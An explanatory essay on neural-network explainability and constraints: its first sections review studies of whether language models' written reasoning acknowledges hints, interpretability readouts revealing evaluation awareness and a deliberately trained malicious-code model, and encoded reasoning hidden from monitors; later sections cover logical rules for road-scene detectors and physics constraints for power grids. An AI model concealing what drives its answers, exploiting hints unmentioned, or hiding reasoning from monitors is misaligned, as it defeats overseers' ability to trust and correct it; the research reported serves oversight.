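1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
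2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in these cases acknowledge the hint.

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

If a hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, because there is no evidence that the hint affected them.

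*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of experiment to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biases into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases shifted models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, using six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

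Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The five types that add text to the question produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer in 29,880 runs, about a third. The sixth type only reorders the options so that the target comes first, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, about 3%. Since models rarely switched to the target without suggestive text, probably few of the other switches were accidental.

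Young then scored the texts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so merely mentioning the hint was not enough. In the other, a program accepted any text with a telltale phrase and passed the rest to a panel of three other language models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
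| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

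The results for the professor hint depend heavily on the definition. Nearly all the texts mention the professor, but according to Claude Sonnet 4 only about half rely on the professor's opinion. A text can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Such a text may be enough for a reader looking for any sign of outside influence, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose the answer.

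The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by phrases and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. By Sonnet's judgments, the 12 models range from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 reaches 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

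Many users see the final reply but not the reasoning before it. In a rougher count by keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a user who reads only the reply will usually not learn of the hint.

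### Informative without being complete

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements that the word "faithful" tends to run together. In rough terms, they are:

- *Sufficiency:* the written reasoning contains enough information to arrive at the answer.
- *Necessity:* the answer depends on the reasoning, so a different text could have led to a different answer.
- *Completeness:* whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the written reasoning.

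If a hint changes the answer but the model's stated reasoning doesn't mention it, that reasoning is incomplete, though it may still have determined much of the answer. Researchers can test whether the stated reasoning was necessary by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on earlier Claude models and, as Young reports, found that the effect varied greatly from task to task.

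Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even when it is strictly unfaithful. A monitor needs only enough information to recognise dangerous behaviour, not a full account of the computation. This argument is most convincing for tasks that a model can complete only by writing out its steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them again. Following a professor's suggestion doesn't require a long calculation, so hint experiments test written reasoning where a model needs it least. Low rates in these experiments do not imply that a model could plan a complicated attack on a computer system without leaving traces in its text.

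The argument has limits, because people cannot always understand the text that a model needs. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded information in their reasoning that human readers could not detect. Training can also weaken the link between text and behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, led models to exploit hints more often, but the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

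Some omissions may also be due to chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports an experiment in which three small models generated many reasoning texts for the same question. It measures faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b-it but below 0.5 for the other two models. With two other types of hint, generating more texts made little difference.

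The paper takes the rise as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness. That is plausible, but the value can reach 0.9 even when few texts mention the hint. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 independent texts did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A monitor who reads only one text would then miss the hint 87% of the time.

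Engineers can also design a system so that its answer depends on the written steps. In a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, the model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and a computer runs the program to get the answer, so the program is a faithful account of how the computer computed it. But *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that explanations from symbolic reasoning don't cover how the network produced the symbols. If the model misreads the question, the computer will run the wrong program. The method also works only for questions that can be translated into programs, which rules out much of what people ask language models.

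### Words the model does not write

Anthropic's researchers have since looked inside the model for reasoning it does not write out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of words.

At each token and layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the numbers in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. These are slopes, as in gradient saliency, but the researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. The lens then computes

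word scores = W · normalise(J · h)

where W is the part of the model that turns its final numbers into a score for every token. The top words are those that h would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model could put into words in many situations, even if it does not do so in this one.

For example, a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", contains the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the state with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping concepts took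 effect in earlier layers than swapping answers did, so the "ant" component was probably not just encoding the answer "6".

The lens also shows that a model can calculate without writing out the steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in turn in successive layers of Opus 4.5. Someone monitoring only the text would see 49 but not the intermediate results, 21 and 42.

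The lens can express in words at most 10% of the total variation in the model's state, but that part has a large influence on this kind of reasoning. In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of each middle step into the part that the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the first part.

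Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this small part to the thoughts people can describe and control, as opposed to the processing that adjusts their posture. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens could help safety work by revealing what a model's text omits. In some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, a sign that the model had recognised the situation as an evaluation. Removing these representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens displayed "secretly" and "trick".

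A readout without such words is much weaker evidence, because many computations bypass this part of the state. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the state. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

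In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of equal length. It broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have used some measure of their length, yet numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked about the length. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A developer who finds no suspicious word therefore can't conclude that the model's output has an innocent explanation.

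## Road scenes: making a detector obey logical rules

Explanations can show that a network has learned something wrong, but someone still has to correct it. A doctor could correct the pneumonia model by redrawing its asthma graph. A network that detects objects in road scenes has no such graphs, but engineers know a lot about what it should never report, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once.

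*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) writes down knowledge of this kind for an existing collection of 22 dashcam videos, each about eight minutes long. People had drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights and labelled each box. There are 41 labels: ten for the agent (such as "pedestrian" or "bus"), 19 for what it is doing (such as "braking" or "red traffic light") and 12 for its location (such as "pavement"). A detector has to find the boxes and give each one a score between 0 and 1 for every label. A label applies if its score exceeds a threshold.

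The researchers added 243 rules:

- 214 rules forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green.
- 27 rules tie a label to others. If something is crossing, for example, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist.
- Two rules require a label to be present. Every box has at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light has at least one location.

The 41 labels can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways, and only 4,985,868 of those combinations satisfy all the rules. Every labelled box in the videos satisfies them. Yet when Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors on this data, more than 90% of each detector's predictions broke at least one rule, and a typical prediction broke about two.

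Many of these violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. At a threshold of 1, no label applies, which breaks only the two rules that require a label. The share of predictions that broke a rule also peaked, at 99%, at the highest threshold plotted, 0.9. But at a threshold of 0.5, all six detectors also labelled some lights both red and green.

### Why obedient examples are not enough

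The usual loss adds up a separate error for each label, so it doesn't account for which labels occur together. Suppose some traffic lights are too far away to tell red from green, and half are red and half are green. The loss is then lowest if the network gives each label a score of 0.5. If we treat the labels as independent, these scores imply a probability of 0.25 that a light is both red and green, although no training example has both labels. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would report both labels for each of these lights.

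A network can also obey a rule on all its training images and break it on new ones. Once it fits the training images almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero, so further training barely changes the network. A new image with a reflection or two lights close together may still produce high scores for both colours.

When a rule connects many labels, small errors can break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained a network to find the shortest path between two points in a 4-by-4 grid. The network made a yes/no decision for each of the 24 connections between neighbouring points. It got 85.91% of these decisions right, but only 6.99% of its answers formed a path between the two points.

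To compare the remedies, suppose a detector gives a traffic light the scores red = 0.8 and green = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports both colors and breaks the rule "not both". The scores also cannot be correct probabilities, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to at most 1, and these add up to 1.4.

### Penalties from fuzzy logic

Training needs a quantity that changes gradually, whereas a rule is either true or false. Fuzzy logic gets around this by allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes a function called a t-norm. There are three common choices:

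| Reading of "a and b" | Truth of "red and green" | Truth of "not both" | Direct effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: a · b | 0.48 | 0.52 | lowers both scores, green faster |
| Gödel: the smaller of a and b | 0.6 | 0.4 | lowers only green |
| Łukasiewicz: a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.4 | 0.6 | lowers both equally |

The engineer then adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α · [(1 − truth of rule 1) + … + (1 − truth of rule 243)]

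where α sets the weight of the rules. The last column of the table follows from the slopes of the penalty. Under the product reading the penalty is red · green, so its slope is 0.8 for green and 0.6 for red.

The choice of reading matters even more for long rules. Suppose all ten agent labels have a score of 0.1. The rule "at least one agent" has a truth value of 0.1 under the Gödel reading, 0.65 under the product reading and 1 under the Łukasiewicz reading, which adds up the scores. The Łukasiewicz penalty is therefore zero, even though every score is far below the threshold.

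Logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can also give different results. Under the product reading, "not both" has a truth of 0.52, but "not red, or red and not green" has a truth of 0.456. Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of the rule that exactly one label applies. One reasonable way of writing it always gave a truth of 1, so the network could learn nothing from it.

On the road videos, Giunchiglia and colleagues tried all three readings with weights of 1, 10 and 100, and none significantly reduced the number of rule-breaking predictions. One likely reason is that the penalty changes gradually, while a prediction either breaks a rule or doesn't. Lowering green from 0.6 to 0.52 reduces the product penalty from 0.48 to about 0.42, but the detector still reports both colours.

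The penalties did improve accuracy, especially when labels were scarce. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) trained one detector on different shares of the labelled data. They measured accuracy by frame mean average precision, which is higher when the detector scores correct boxes above wrong ones for each label, averaged over the labels. To count as correct, a box must also overlap the true box sufficiently.

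| Penalty | 10% of labels | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The detector without a penalty scored slightly higher with 75% of the labels than with all of them, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The gain of almost four points with 20% of the labels is less likely to be noise. A penalty needs no labels, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images. With 10% of the labels, adding such images raised the gain from 1.85 to 2.75 points.

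The experiment first required a way to compute the penalty with less memory. A detector considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, and the standard method stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label, which Stoian and colleagues estimated takes more than 100 GiB. Since most of the rules mention only two labels, their version goes through the labels one by one and updates only the rules that contain each label. This takes less than 25 GiB. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, covers this work and a related detector, MOD-CL, which also adds a rule penalty to its loss.

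### Semantic loss

Xu and colleagues avoid the arbitrary choices of fuzzy logic by asking a question about probability. If we decided each label independently at random, using the network's scores as probabilities, how likely would the result be to obey the rule? In the example there are four possible results:

| Combination | Probability | Allowed? | Probability after removing the forbidden case |
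|---|---|---|---|
| red and green | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no | 0 |
| red only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes | 0.615 |
| green only | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes | 0.231 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | yes | 0.154 |

The allowed combinations add up to 0.52. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this sum:

semantic loss = −ln(total probability of the allowed combinations) = −ln 0.52 ≈ 0.65

The semantic loss is zero when the network assigns probability 1 to an allowed combination, and grows without limit as the probability it assigns to a forbidden one approaches 1. Writing the same rule in a different way doesn't change the loss, because the same combinations are still allowed.

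For this one rule, the product reading also gives 0.52, but the two methods differ when rules share labels. Suppose the light also has an amber score of 0.5, and at most one colour may apply. The allowed combinations then have a total probability of 0.30. Under the product reading, the three pairwise rules have truth values of 0.52, 0.6 and 0.7. Multiplying these gives only 0.22, because it treats the rules as independent.

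The example also shows why such a loss helps most when labels are scarce. If someone has labelled the light "red only", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.32, or 1.14, which is the semantic loss of 0.65 plus 0.49 for choosing the right combination among the allowed ones. The ordinary loss therefore already includes the semantic loss when an image has a label that obeys the rule. An unlabelled image has no ordinary loss, so the rule adds new information. Xu and colleagues found this pattern with handwritten digits, where the rule is that exactly one of ten labels applies. With 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With all images labelled, it made practically no difference.

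Extra weight on the rule can still help with fully labelled data if the rule is complicated. In the grid problem, semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 6.99% to 69.89%, though about 30% of answers were still not valid paths. Like the fuzzy penalties, semantic loss only affects training, so it does not guarantee that the network will obey the rule on new inputs.

### Correcting the output

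A hard constraint has to act on the output itself. Giunchiglia and colleagues passed each prediction to a solver, a program that looks for the smallest change to the labels that makes all 243 rules hold. This took about a millisecond or less. The corrected prediction always obeys the rules, whatever the image and however poor the network's prediction. A detector trained only with penalties would need a separate proof that it obeys them. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tests a limited form of compliance on the road videos, namely whether small changes to an image make two six-layer networks break rules they had obeyed.

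The cost assigned to each change turned out to be important. If every change costs the same, removing "red" is as good as removing "green" in the example, even though the network is more confident of red. This policy lowered accuracy for all six detectors. A better policy multiplies the network's confidence in its decision by its past precision on that label, so that the solver prefers to change doubtful decisions. The table shows the results for boxes that overlap the true box by at least half:

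| Detector | Unchanged | Łukasiewicz penalty | Fewest changes | Weighted changes | Penalty and weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

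The best combination raised the top score from 30.78 to 31.81. Nearly all of that gain came from the penalty. The solver guaranteed that the output obeyed every rule and hardly affected accuracy. These are the best results over several penalty weights and thresholds, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The scores also show that a detector can obey all 243 rules and still get many boxes and labels wrong.

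### Building the rule into the network

A solver that runs after training cannot help the network learn. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead replace the network's last layer with one that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero:

P(combination) = q(combination) · c(combination) / Z

Here q is the probability from the network, c is 1 for allowed combinations and 0 for forbidden ones, and Z is the total probability of the allowed ones. The last column of the table of four combinations shows this calculation, with Z = 0.52. The layer outputs "red only", the most probable combination. Since the network trains with this layer in place, it learns to choose among allowed answers.

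To keep the guarantee, the system must choose a whole combination of labels instead of applying a threshold to each one. If exactly one of ten agent labels must apply and all ten are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would select none of them and break the rule.

The network's q can also be a mixture of several sets of scores, so the labels need not be independent. For the distant traffic light, one set could be "certainly red, not green" and another "certainly green, not red", each with weight one half. This mixture expresses the uncertainty correctly and gives "both" a probability of zero even before the rule applies.

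Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid experiment and added a harder one, in which the network has to find the cheapest route across a map from the computer game Warcraft II:

| Problem and method | Whole answer right | Single decisions right | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, no rule | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Grid, semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Grid, constraint layer | 37.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
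| Warcraft, no rule | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| Warcraft, semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
| Warcraft, constraint layer | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

On the Warcraft maps, the layer got many more whole routes right but slightly fewer individual decisions. Its wrong routes are still complete, but they may share few squares with the right answer. For a vehicle that has to follow the route, a complete detour is more useful than an almost perfect route with a gap, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the detours cost only slightly more than the best route. A wrong description of a road scene has no such value, even if its labels are consistent.

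### The cost of counting

Both semantic loss and the constraint layer need the total probability of the allowed combinations. With two labels we can list all four combinations, but with 41 there are 2⁴¹. If every label has a probability of one half, all combinations are equally likely, and the total is the number of allowed combinations divided by 2ⁿ for n labels. So if we could compute the total quickly, we could also quickly count the solutions of any logical formula. This makes the problem #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is also at least as hard as the 3-SAT puzzles from the section on aircraft, because if we can count the solutions, we know whether there are any.

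Many practical rules have a structure that avoids the listing. For "at most one colour", we can go through the labels in order and keep only two numbers, the probability that no label has applied so far and the probability that exactly one has:

| After | None so far | Exactly one so far |
|---|---|---|
| red (0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| green (0.6) | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 |
| amber (0.5) | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.26 |

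The last row adds up to 0.30, the same total as before. For 41 labels this takes 41 steps instead of trillions of combinations.

A scheme of sums and products like this is an arithmetic circuit. It gives correct probabilities if every sum adds cases that exclude each other and every product multiplies parts that concern different labels. A program called a knowledge compiler turns rules into such a circuit. The same circuit works for every image, with new scores each time, and computing time is proportional to the circuit's size. Ahmed and colleagues represent q with probabilistic circuits, a more general kind whose sums have weights that the network can set.

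Compilation does not remove the difficulty, because the circuit can grow exponentially when rules connect the labels in many ways. Ahmed and colleagues put the size of the circuit for the Warcraft maps, which have only 12 by 12 squares, at 10¹⁰.

Graphics processors can speed up the evaluation, but they work best when they do the same operation on many numbers at once. Circuits have irregular connections, so programs usually computed them one node at a time on ordinary processors. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) sort the nodes into layers that each depend only on the layer before, so a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once. They report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, but the circuit still has to be compiled first and fit into memory.

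When a circuit would be too large, researchers approximate. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that even the slopes needed for training are intractable to compute in general. It also shows that a fixed number of randomly drawn allowed combinations is enough to estimate the slopes with a guaranteed accuracy. But drawing these combinations can be hard, because finding even one is NP-complete in general. The paper finds that existing approximations typically scale poorly and lack guarantees.

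Marra and colleagues describe several newer approaches. "Anytime" methods keep a lower and an upper bound on the total, tighten them step by step, and can stop at any point. In the example with three colours, suppose the program has so far found only that "none" (0.04) and "red only" (0.16) are allowed and that every combination with red and green (0.48) is forbidden. The total must then lie between 0.20 and 0.52. A 2026 method called DPNL searches for relevant combinations only as it needs them, and a variant stops early with proven bounds. A-NeSI trains a second network to imitate the calculation, which is fast, but someone has to check how good the imitation is.

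A system can enforce rules without any of these totals. The solver for the road videos only had to find one good combination, so it never computed a probability for all allowed combinations. Engineers can therefore use an approximation that takes little computation during training and a solver for the final answer. Marra and colleagues mention a protein-design system of this type, which trains on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

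### When the rule is wrong

All these methods assume that the rules are true. Giunchiglia and colleagues removed every rule that some labelled box in the dataset broke, so none of the remaining rules could be wrong on the videos they used. They never included "pedestrians cross at crossings", because people don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing moves towards and away from the car at once, which is surely true but conflicted with errors in the labels. They could have used the rule to find those errors instead, and the paper suggests that rules could help prevent labelling mistakes.

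On other roads, even the rule about red and green can fail, since some traffic lights show a red light together with a green arrow. A wrong rule does more harm when it is enforced more strictly. A detector trained with a penalty could still learn to report both lights if the training images showed them together, but a detector with a constraint layer could never do so. For the same reason, it could not report a horse or a runaway car crossing the road as "crossing".

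The rules are also incomplete. Each applies to one box in one frame, so a detector may report the same light as red, green and red again in three successive frames without breaking any rule. The rules don't ensure that the reported colour is correct, either. If the light in the running example is green, the constraint layer still reports red.

Forcing the output to be consistent can even make a nearly right answer worse. Suppose a detector gives a box the scores car = 0.51, pedestrian = 0.49 and crossing = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports a crossing car, which breaks a rule. The solver that makes the fewest changes removes "crossing" and reports a car. The constraint layer compares the allowed combinations and gives "pedestrian, crossing" a probability of 81%, because a car would mean that the confident "crossing" score was wrong. If the box shows a crossing pedestrian, the solver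 has removed the only correct label. If it shows a car, the layer has turned one mistake into three. Both answers are consistent, so readers can't tell from either that the detector was unsure.

Marra and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2026 workshop of the French national research organisation CNRS, accept much of this. They write that incorrect or overly strict constraints can reduce performance, and that engineers have to decide which knowledge to encode, how strongly to enforce it and under what assumptions. They add that a system can reject an output instead of repairing it. In the car example, the allowed combinations had a total probability of only 27% before the layer rescaled them. The repaired output doesn't show this total, but the layer computes it anyway, and a low value could prompt the car to slow down or check another sensor.

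They are less willing to accept three general objections to combining networks with symbolic rules:

- *The symbolic part must be differentiable.* It need not be, because only the network needs slopes for training. A solver can correct the network's answer, for example, and the network can then train on the corrected answer as if it were a label.
- *The labels must be independent.* This is a choice that some systems make, and others model the connections between labels directly.
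- *Exact calculation is too slow, so the approach cannot scale.* The cost depends on the structure of the rules and on the accuracy required, and approximate methods can handle many cases that exact ones cannot.

The cited examples are enough to refute the objections as general claims, but they do not show that a given set of rules will take little computation to enforce. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference can remain hard and that approximations can weaken accuracy or guarantees. Training on corrected answers is also risky because a network that learns from a consistent but wrong correction will become more confident in it.

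## Power grids: making predictions obey physical laws

The rules for road scenes restrict which labels can occur together. In engineering, expert knowledge more often takes the form of equations. Grid operators, for example, must decide how much power each generator produces. Supply must match demand, no line may carry more than its limit, and each generator and voltage must stay within its range. Finding the cheapest settings that meet these conditions is called optimal power flow.

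Optimisation programs can solve this problem, but they take time on a large grid. In *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that real-time electricity markets may need new settings every five minutes, and that conventional solvers are often too slow for this. A trained neural network can propose settings in milliseconds, but it only approximates the solver's answer, and ordinary training does not ensure that those settings obey physical laws.

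### Three megawatts too many

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW) and a neural network assigns 62 MW to one generator and 41 MW to another. The total, 103 MW, exceeds demand by 3 MW.

One remedy is a penalty during training. If the rest of the loss pulls the two outputs p₁ and p₂ towards 62 and 41, we can write

loss = (p₁ − 62)² + (p₂ − 41)² + λ · (p₁ + p₂ − 100)²

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The lowest loss leaves an excess of 3/(1 + 2λ) MW. That is 1 MW for λ = 1, about 0.14 MW for λ = 10 and 0.015 MW for λ = 100. A larger weight makes the error smaller but never removes it, and for a demand that did not occur in training the error may be larger.

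A projection instead replaces the proposal with the nearest valid one. The nearest pair that adds up to 100 is 60.5 and 39.5, which takes 1.5 MW from each generator. If the first generator can produce at most 60 MW, the nearest valid pair is 60 and 40. The result meets both conditions whatever the network proposes, as long as a valid pair exists. But it may not be the cheapest valid pair. If the second generator were cheaper to run and could produce up to 80 MW, the cheapest settings would be 20 and 80.

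The network can also train with the projection in place, which requires the slopes of the corrected values with respect to the proposed ones. Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, give the formula for linear constraints:

slopes = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

Here I is the identity matrix, and A has one row of coefficients for each constraint that applies. When only the balance constraint applies, A is (1, 1) and the formula gives slopes of ½ and −½, so raising the first proposal by 1 MW raises the first corrected value by 0.5 MW and lowers the second by the same amount. Once the 60 MW limit also applies, all the slopes are zero, so the corrected answer stays at 60 and 40 when the proposal changes slightly, and the network learns nothing from this case. Engineers can avoid this by adding the distance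 between the proposal and the correction to the loss.

Curved constraints are harder to enforce. A power line carries active power P, which does useful work, and reactive power Q, which flows back and forth but still takes up capacity. A typical limit is P² + Q² ≤ 10,000. Alam and colleagues replace such a curve with a straight line near the neural network's proposal. If the network proposes P = 90 and Q = 60, the left side is 11,700. One correction changes these values to about 83.5 and 55.6, which brings the left side down to about 10,060, still slightly over the limit. Alam and colleagues describe constraint satisfaction as guaranteed but report a rate of 99.2%, and this approximation may be one reason for the gap.

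### Differential equations as a penalty

In many physics problems, the unknown is a function u of position and time. A differential equation relates the function's rates of change and must hold at every point. A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t as inputs and outputs the value u(x, t). Its loss includes a penalty for violating the equation at randomly chosen points.

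The best-known study of how this fails is by Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. One of their test problems was the convection equation, which describes a pattern that moves at a constant speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0

The first term is the rate of change over time and the second is β times the slope in space. The pattern was a sine wave on a circle, so the exact answer is sin(x − βt). The loss had three parts:

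loss = (squared error at time 0) + λ · (average of (∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x)²) + (squared mismatch where the ends of the circle meet)

The researchers used a network with four layers of 50 neurons, tried a wide range of learning rates and averaged the errors over at least ten runs. They also tried curriculum training, where they first trained the network on the problem at a low speed, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a higher speed.

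| Speed β | Relative error, ordinary training | Relative error, curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The same network did well with curriculum training, so it was large enough to represent the answer. The difficulty was finding the right weights. Krishnapriyan and colleagues plotted the loss for weights near the trained ones. The plot was smooth for low speeds but irregular for higher speeds, where training got stuck at a high loss. Reducing λ made the plot smoother, but the network's answer no longer obeyed the equation.

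*Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) describes a similar experiment with a substance that both moves and spreads out. A network could learn the solution from its exact values but failed when it had to learn from the equation.

The convection equation also has an easy wrong answer, because any constant has zero rates of change and so satisfies it exactly. A network can therefore match the wave at time 0, flatten out soon afterwards and violate the equation only briefly. Results in *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) are consistent with this. For a starting wave of 1 + sin(x) and β = 30, an ordinary physics-informed network had a relative error of 57.3%, close to the 57.7% that predicting 1 everywhere would give.

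That paper trains one network on a whole family of equations with different coefficients, which reduced the error to 9.2%. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also reduced errors by solving for one short time interval after another. For a chemical reaction combined with diffusion, errors fell from 51–96% to 1–3%. These methods make training more likely to succeed, but the equation is still a soft constraint. Much of the 2026 work on power grids instead leaves the equations to a solver that runs as part of the network.

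### Laws built into the architecture

For the convection equation, we could have avoided the penalty by giving the network g the single input x − βt instead of x and t separately. If u = g(x − βt), then ∂u/∂t = −β · g′ and ∂u/∂x = g′, where g′ is the slope of g. The two terms of the equation therefore cancel at every point and for any weights, and training only has to fit the wave at time 0. The shape of the wave can still be wrong. This approach also requires knowing the form of all solutions in advance, which we rarely do.

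Conservation laws are often easier to build in. Krishnapriyan and colleagues mention networks that do this for energy or momentum. One type, the Hamiltonian neural network, learns a single function H of position q and momentum p and computes the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along this motion, H changes at the rate ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q, which is zero. The model therefore conserves H for any weights, apart from small errors from the computer's time steps. H may still differ from the true energy, and a network of this type could not describe a pendulum slowed by friction.

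Symmetries work in a similar way. The right settings for a grid do not depend on how engineers number its nodes, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. A graph neural network uses the same weights at every node and adds up the information from neighbouring nodes. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, renumbering the nodes only reorders the outputs. This holds for every input, but it does not ensure that supply equals demand.

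### Letting a solver complete the answer

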